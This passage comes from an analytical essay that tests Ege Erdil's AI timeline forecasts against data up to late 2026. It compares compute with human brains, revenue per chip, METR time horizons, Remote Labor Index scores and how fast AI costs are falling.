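The speedup at Anthropic does not meet Erdil's condition. On Cotra's figures, the company's algorithms were improving two to three times as fast as before, not ten times, and growing compute probably supplied part of the gain. The evidence also refutes neither Erdil's forecast nor the loop. His decade runs until April 2035, and a company would pass through a twofold speedup whether it was heading for a tenfold one or about to level off at threefold. Telling these cases apart would require knowing whether the acceleration continues when experimental compute stops growing, and AI companies have strong reasons not to run that experiment.

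METR's result counts against Erdil's other prediction, that algorithmic progress would not accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. AI had not done so by October 2026. Erdil could still be right if the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, but METR's central estimate is a substantial acceleration by any ordinary standard.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

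In his later discussion with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave the software-only singularity a 10 to 20% chance within three years, up from about 10% within ten years in the essay. He was also describing a more extreme version than before, with perhaps ten years of progress in six months, a twentyfold speedup. He went no higher because he thought the evidence did not justify it. Expecting such a singularity requires believing that AI can become ten times more efficient, many times over, at using a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data.

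Kokotajlo, whose own figure was above 50%, thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expected progress to accelerate after that, more likely than not by a lot. His forecast requires both steps, so each must have a probability above 50% for the total to exceed 50%. If they were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 71%. He can reach that on the first step by counting 2028 as well as 2027. The second step depends on how far labour can replace compute, which the published estimates don't settle.

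Erdil also counts the shortage of real-world data among the things that would stop the loop. Kokotajlo, however, expects automated researchers to fix AI's need for so much data, along with other weaknesses, relatively quickly.

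## The claim that AI workers will need vast computing power

Erdil expected the first AI able to do all remote work to need at least as much inference compute (the compute for running finished models) as the brains of the people it replaced, and not to work much faster than they did. Such an AI would replace few people if the world had too few chips to run it. Many forecasters with short timelines expect no such shortage, because AI that can do a task usually soon does it far faster and more cheaply than people. Erdil thought this pattern would not hold for most remote work.

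### Moravec's paradox

His reason was Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for humans, such as perception and movement, are often hard for computers, while tasks hard for humans are often easy for computers. The usual explanation is that brains evolved to see and move efficiently over hundreds of millions of years, but have had almost no time to evolve efficient arithmetic. A computer can therefore beat a brain at arithmetic with very little compute, but needs more to beat it at the things brains do well.

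Erdil roughly estimated that computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but are only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at agentic tasks, in which AI takes a series of actions towards a goal. His agentic example was Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Agents and reasoning models write a lot of intermediate text before each action or answer, which takes compute. He expected AI to become even slower and more expensive as people gave it longer tasks and ones that mix text with images or sound.

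However, the three tasks differ in how long computers have been able to do them, as well as in difficulty. Computers have done arithmetic for about 80 years and translated well for about a decade, while Deep Research was less than three months old when the essay came out. If AI's advantage at a task grows in the years after it first learns the task, this difference in time explains some of the drop from billions to ten.

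Remote work also excludes the physical jobs where the brain's advantage should be greatest. In March, Erdil (2025) had argued in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that scientific reasoning should be relatively easy to automate, because brains are unlikely to have very efficient algorithms for it. The same could be true of tax law, but it is less likely to be true of noticing that a client is unhappy, which is also part of many remote jobs.

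### Comparing chips with brains

To get a date from this argument, Erdil compared the total computing power of the world's chips with that of all human brains. He assumed a brain does about 1e15 FLOP/s (1 followed by 15 zeros), about the same as one H100 chip, so eight billion brains do 8e24 FLOP/s, or roughly 1e25.

If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, he estimated, a dollar will buy about 3e20 FLOP in 20 years. He combined this with what he called a generous $10 trillion a year of spending on data-centre compute. A year has about 3.15e7 seconds, so the total is

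3e20 FLOP per dollar × $1e13 per year ÷ 3.15e7 seconds per year ≈ 1e26 FLOP/s.

That is about ten times the compute of all human brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips provided only about 4e21 FLOP/s, equal to four million brains, or one brain for every 2,000 people.

The total must grow about 1.65-fold a year to rise from 4e21 to 1e26 by 2045. With smooth growth, it would pass the combined computing power of all human brains around 2040, which leaves the estimate a margin of about five years. The table shows how long this would take under other assumptions. Its faster growth rate, 2.6-fold a year, is the rate Li found for AI compute over a recent year in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

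| What AI compute has to match | Years from the end of 2024, growing 1.65-fold a year | Growing 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people, 1e16 FLOP/s each | 20 | 10 |
| 8 billion people, 1e15 each (Erdil) | 15 | 8 |
| 800 million people, 1e15 each, or 8 billion at 1e14 | 11 | 6 |
| 800 million people, 1e14 each | 6 | 3 |

The calculation multiplies the brain estimate by the number of workers, so a tenfold change in either moves the date by 4.6 years at the slower growth rate and 2.4 years at the faster one. Both numbers are uncertain. In 1999, the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at around 1e16 operations per second. Erdil's eight billion people include children, pensioners and plumbers, whom AI doesn't have to replace to automate remote work. A full-time employee also works only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, while a chip can run for nearly all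 of them.

The growth rate matters most, and it depends largely on spending. If Nvidia's revenue kept doubling every year, it would reach $10 trillion in the spring of 2031, 14 years earlier than in Erdil's calculation. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) use an estimate that chips improve by about 30% a year for the same money. At that rate, $10 trillion would buy about one-fortieth as much computing power in 2031 as in 2045, or about 2.5e24 FLOP/s. This is a third of what Erdil's eight billion brains need but three times what 800 million need. His compute argument therefore gives a date in the 2040s only if spending grows slowly, which his revenue argument was meant to show.

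### Why a brain's worth of compute might be too much

One commenter asked why AI should need as much inference compute as a person, since a future architecture could run on far less than a brain does. Erdil had based his estimate partly on AI's poor sample efficiency, meaning that it needs more data than people do to learn the same thing. The commenter objected that sample efficiency concerns training, since today's models do not change once they are in use.

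The objection is sound for a model already trained for the job, but an AI that had to learn a job while doing it would need compute for learning too. Erdil's claim also concerns only the first systems able to do the work. He had pointed out in March that, about two years earlier, the training compute of the largest AI models had passed 1e24 FLOP, roughly what a brain uses in its first 30 years. The models still could not do everything people can, so he inferred that their algorithms were worse than the brain's in many areas. He expected the first human-level AI to make up for this with extra compute. This is a reasonable guess, but developers could find better algorithms first.

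A LessWrong commenter thought Erdil was wrong to assume that AI workers would be about as fast and clever as the people they replace. The commenter argued that companies can already pay more to run AI over ten times faster. If speed is valuable enough in some fields, they will use fast, expensive AI there long before they automate everything else, and it will do far more per FLOP than a typical person. By the time AI reaches the last remote jobs, it will probably be well beyond human ability. Erdil accepted that companies might replace the most productive workers first, but expected this to matter mainly in the long run. In the commenter's scenario, AI would have large effects sooner, though automating the remaining jobs would still require chips.

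### Revenue per chip

Erdil supported his view of the near term with a rough estimate of the AI industry's revenue per H100 equivalent. In early 2025 the world had a few million H100 equivalents, and the industry's revenue was a few tens of billions of dollars a year. The ratio was therefore only about $10,000 a year, close to the world's economic output per person. It had stayed roughly constant since ChatGPT came out, even though AI had become much more capable, because revenue had grown only as fast as the industry's supply of chips. Erdil did not expect the ratio to rise dramatically until AI had automated the economy, and he would not have been surprised if it fell by 2030.

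The LessWrong commenter replied that this may reflect the market for compute rather than what AI can do. Computing power equal to one brain cost about $2 an hour, while a US worker cost between $7 and $100. Competing AI companies cannot charge much more for a chip's work than the chip costs. At $2 an hour, an H100 running all year costs about $17,500, which is not far from Erdil's $10,000, especially since many chips are training models and earn nothing directly. If AI became ten times more useful while chips stayed plentiful, most of the benefit would go to customers and revenue per chip would hardly change.

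This reply removes most of the ratio's value as evidence about productivity, but the ratio is still useful for checking Erdil's other numbers. At $10,000 per H100 equivalent, the $20 trillion of revenue in his first argument would require two billion H100 equivalents, or 2e24 FLOP/s. That is a quarter of his figure for all human brains. Compute growing 1.65-fold a year would reach 2e24 FLOP/s in about 2037.

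### Chips and revenue up to late 2026

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the AI computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total capacity was Nvidia's 4e21 FLOP/s at the end of 2024 and has since grown 2.6-fold a year, it had reached about 19 million H100 equivalents by August 2026. The generative AI industry was then taking in nearly $200 billion a year, so each H100 equivalent brought in about $10,000 a year, as in Erdil's essay.

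That match is partly luck, because dividing "low tens of billions" by "low millions" can give almost anything from $4,000 to $15,000. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 16-fold between the start of 2025 and August 2026, while chips grew about fivefold on the same assumption. Unless the two companies mostly took that revenue from rivals, revenue per chip has probably risen. So far there is no sign of either the fall that Erdil thought possible or a rise by orders of magnitude.

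FLOP/s may also understate how fast the supply of AI labour is growing. Li found that while compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because newer chips are better at this kind of work than their raw speed suggests. At that rate, AI would close Erdil's 2,000-fold gap with human brains in five years, though one year of growth is weak evidence of a trend.

Epoch AI has also estimated how many agents the chips could run, which provides a rough check on Erdil's figure of one brain's worth of compute per worker. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected chip production from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarce component, between 2025 and 2027. They found that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.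 If the world's stock of computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 70 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. These figures imply that an agent on a top model would need between a fraction of an H100 equivalent and a few of them, and an agent on a cheaper model less than a tenth of one.

Erdil's figure is therefore about right for the best current models. But they cannot yet do every remote job, and an AI capable of that might need much more or much less compute.

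### Long tasks and freelance projects

AI has improved quickly at the long agentic work that Erdil expected to be slow and expensive. METR, which assessed Anthropic's acceleration, measures this improvement with a "time horizon". *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR rates each software task by how long a human expert would need, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12 hours, although METR had so few long tasks that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

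*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In January, Cotra expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave about a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

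AI did much worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Current models lack the ability to do tasks like these, where answers are hard to check automatically, and running the same models on more chips would not change that.

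The Remote Labor Index comes closer to Erdil's milestone. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

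The index partly fills the gap Erdil saw in the benchmarks of April 2025, and its rise is hard to reconcile with a wait of two more decades. But it tests freelance projects, which have a brief and an end, while many employees also have to work out what needs doing and remember what happened last year. A success rate also doesn't measure how much compute each project took, which is the subject of Erdil's third claim.

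### Old tasks get cheaper while the newest cost more

Existing AI capabilities have quickly become much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

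Prices have fallen more slowly by a broader measure. Zhu (2026) compared list prices across the market in *The Price of Intelligence* and found that the price per token (a short piece of text), adjusted for the models' capability, fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task fell, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's data, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

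Both results are consistent with Erdil's claim, which was about tasks AI has only just become able to do. Gundlach and colleagues found that between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The second cost rose because the best models were larger and reasoned at greater length. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. This supports Erdil's expectation that AI would become more expensive as it took on harder work.

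But the cost of a task falls quickly once AI can do it. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest just after AI first reaches a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and still fall 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the first AI able to do the last remote jobs costs 100 times as much as a person, a 13-fold annual decline would bring its cost down to a person's in 1.8 years. A threefold annual decline, the rate Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms alone, would take just over four years. Even if Erdil is right that the first such AI will need enormous amounts of compute, the delay at these rates would be years rather than decades.

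These rates come from benchmarks, where a small model can learn to match a large one's score without matching its range of abilities. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article expected the cost of open-ended work to fall much more slowly, because that cost includes failed attempts and paying people to check the output. Cheaper compute lowers the cost of failed attempts but doesn't reduce the hours people spend checking.
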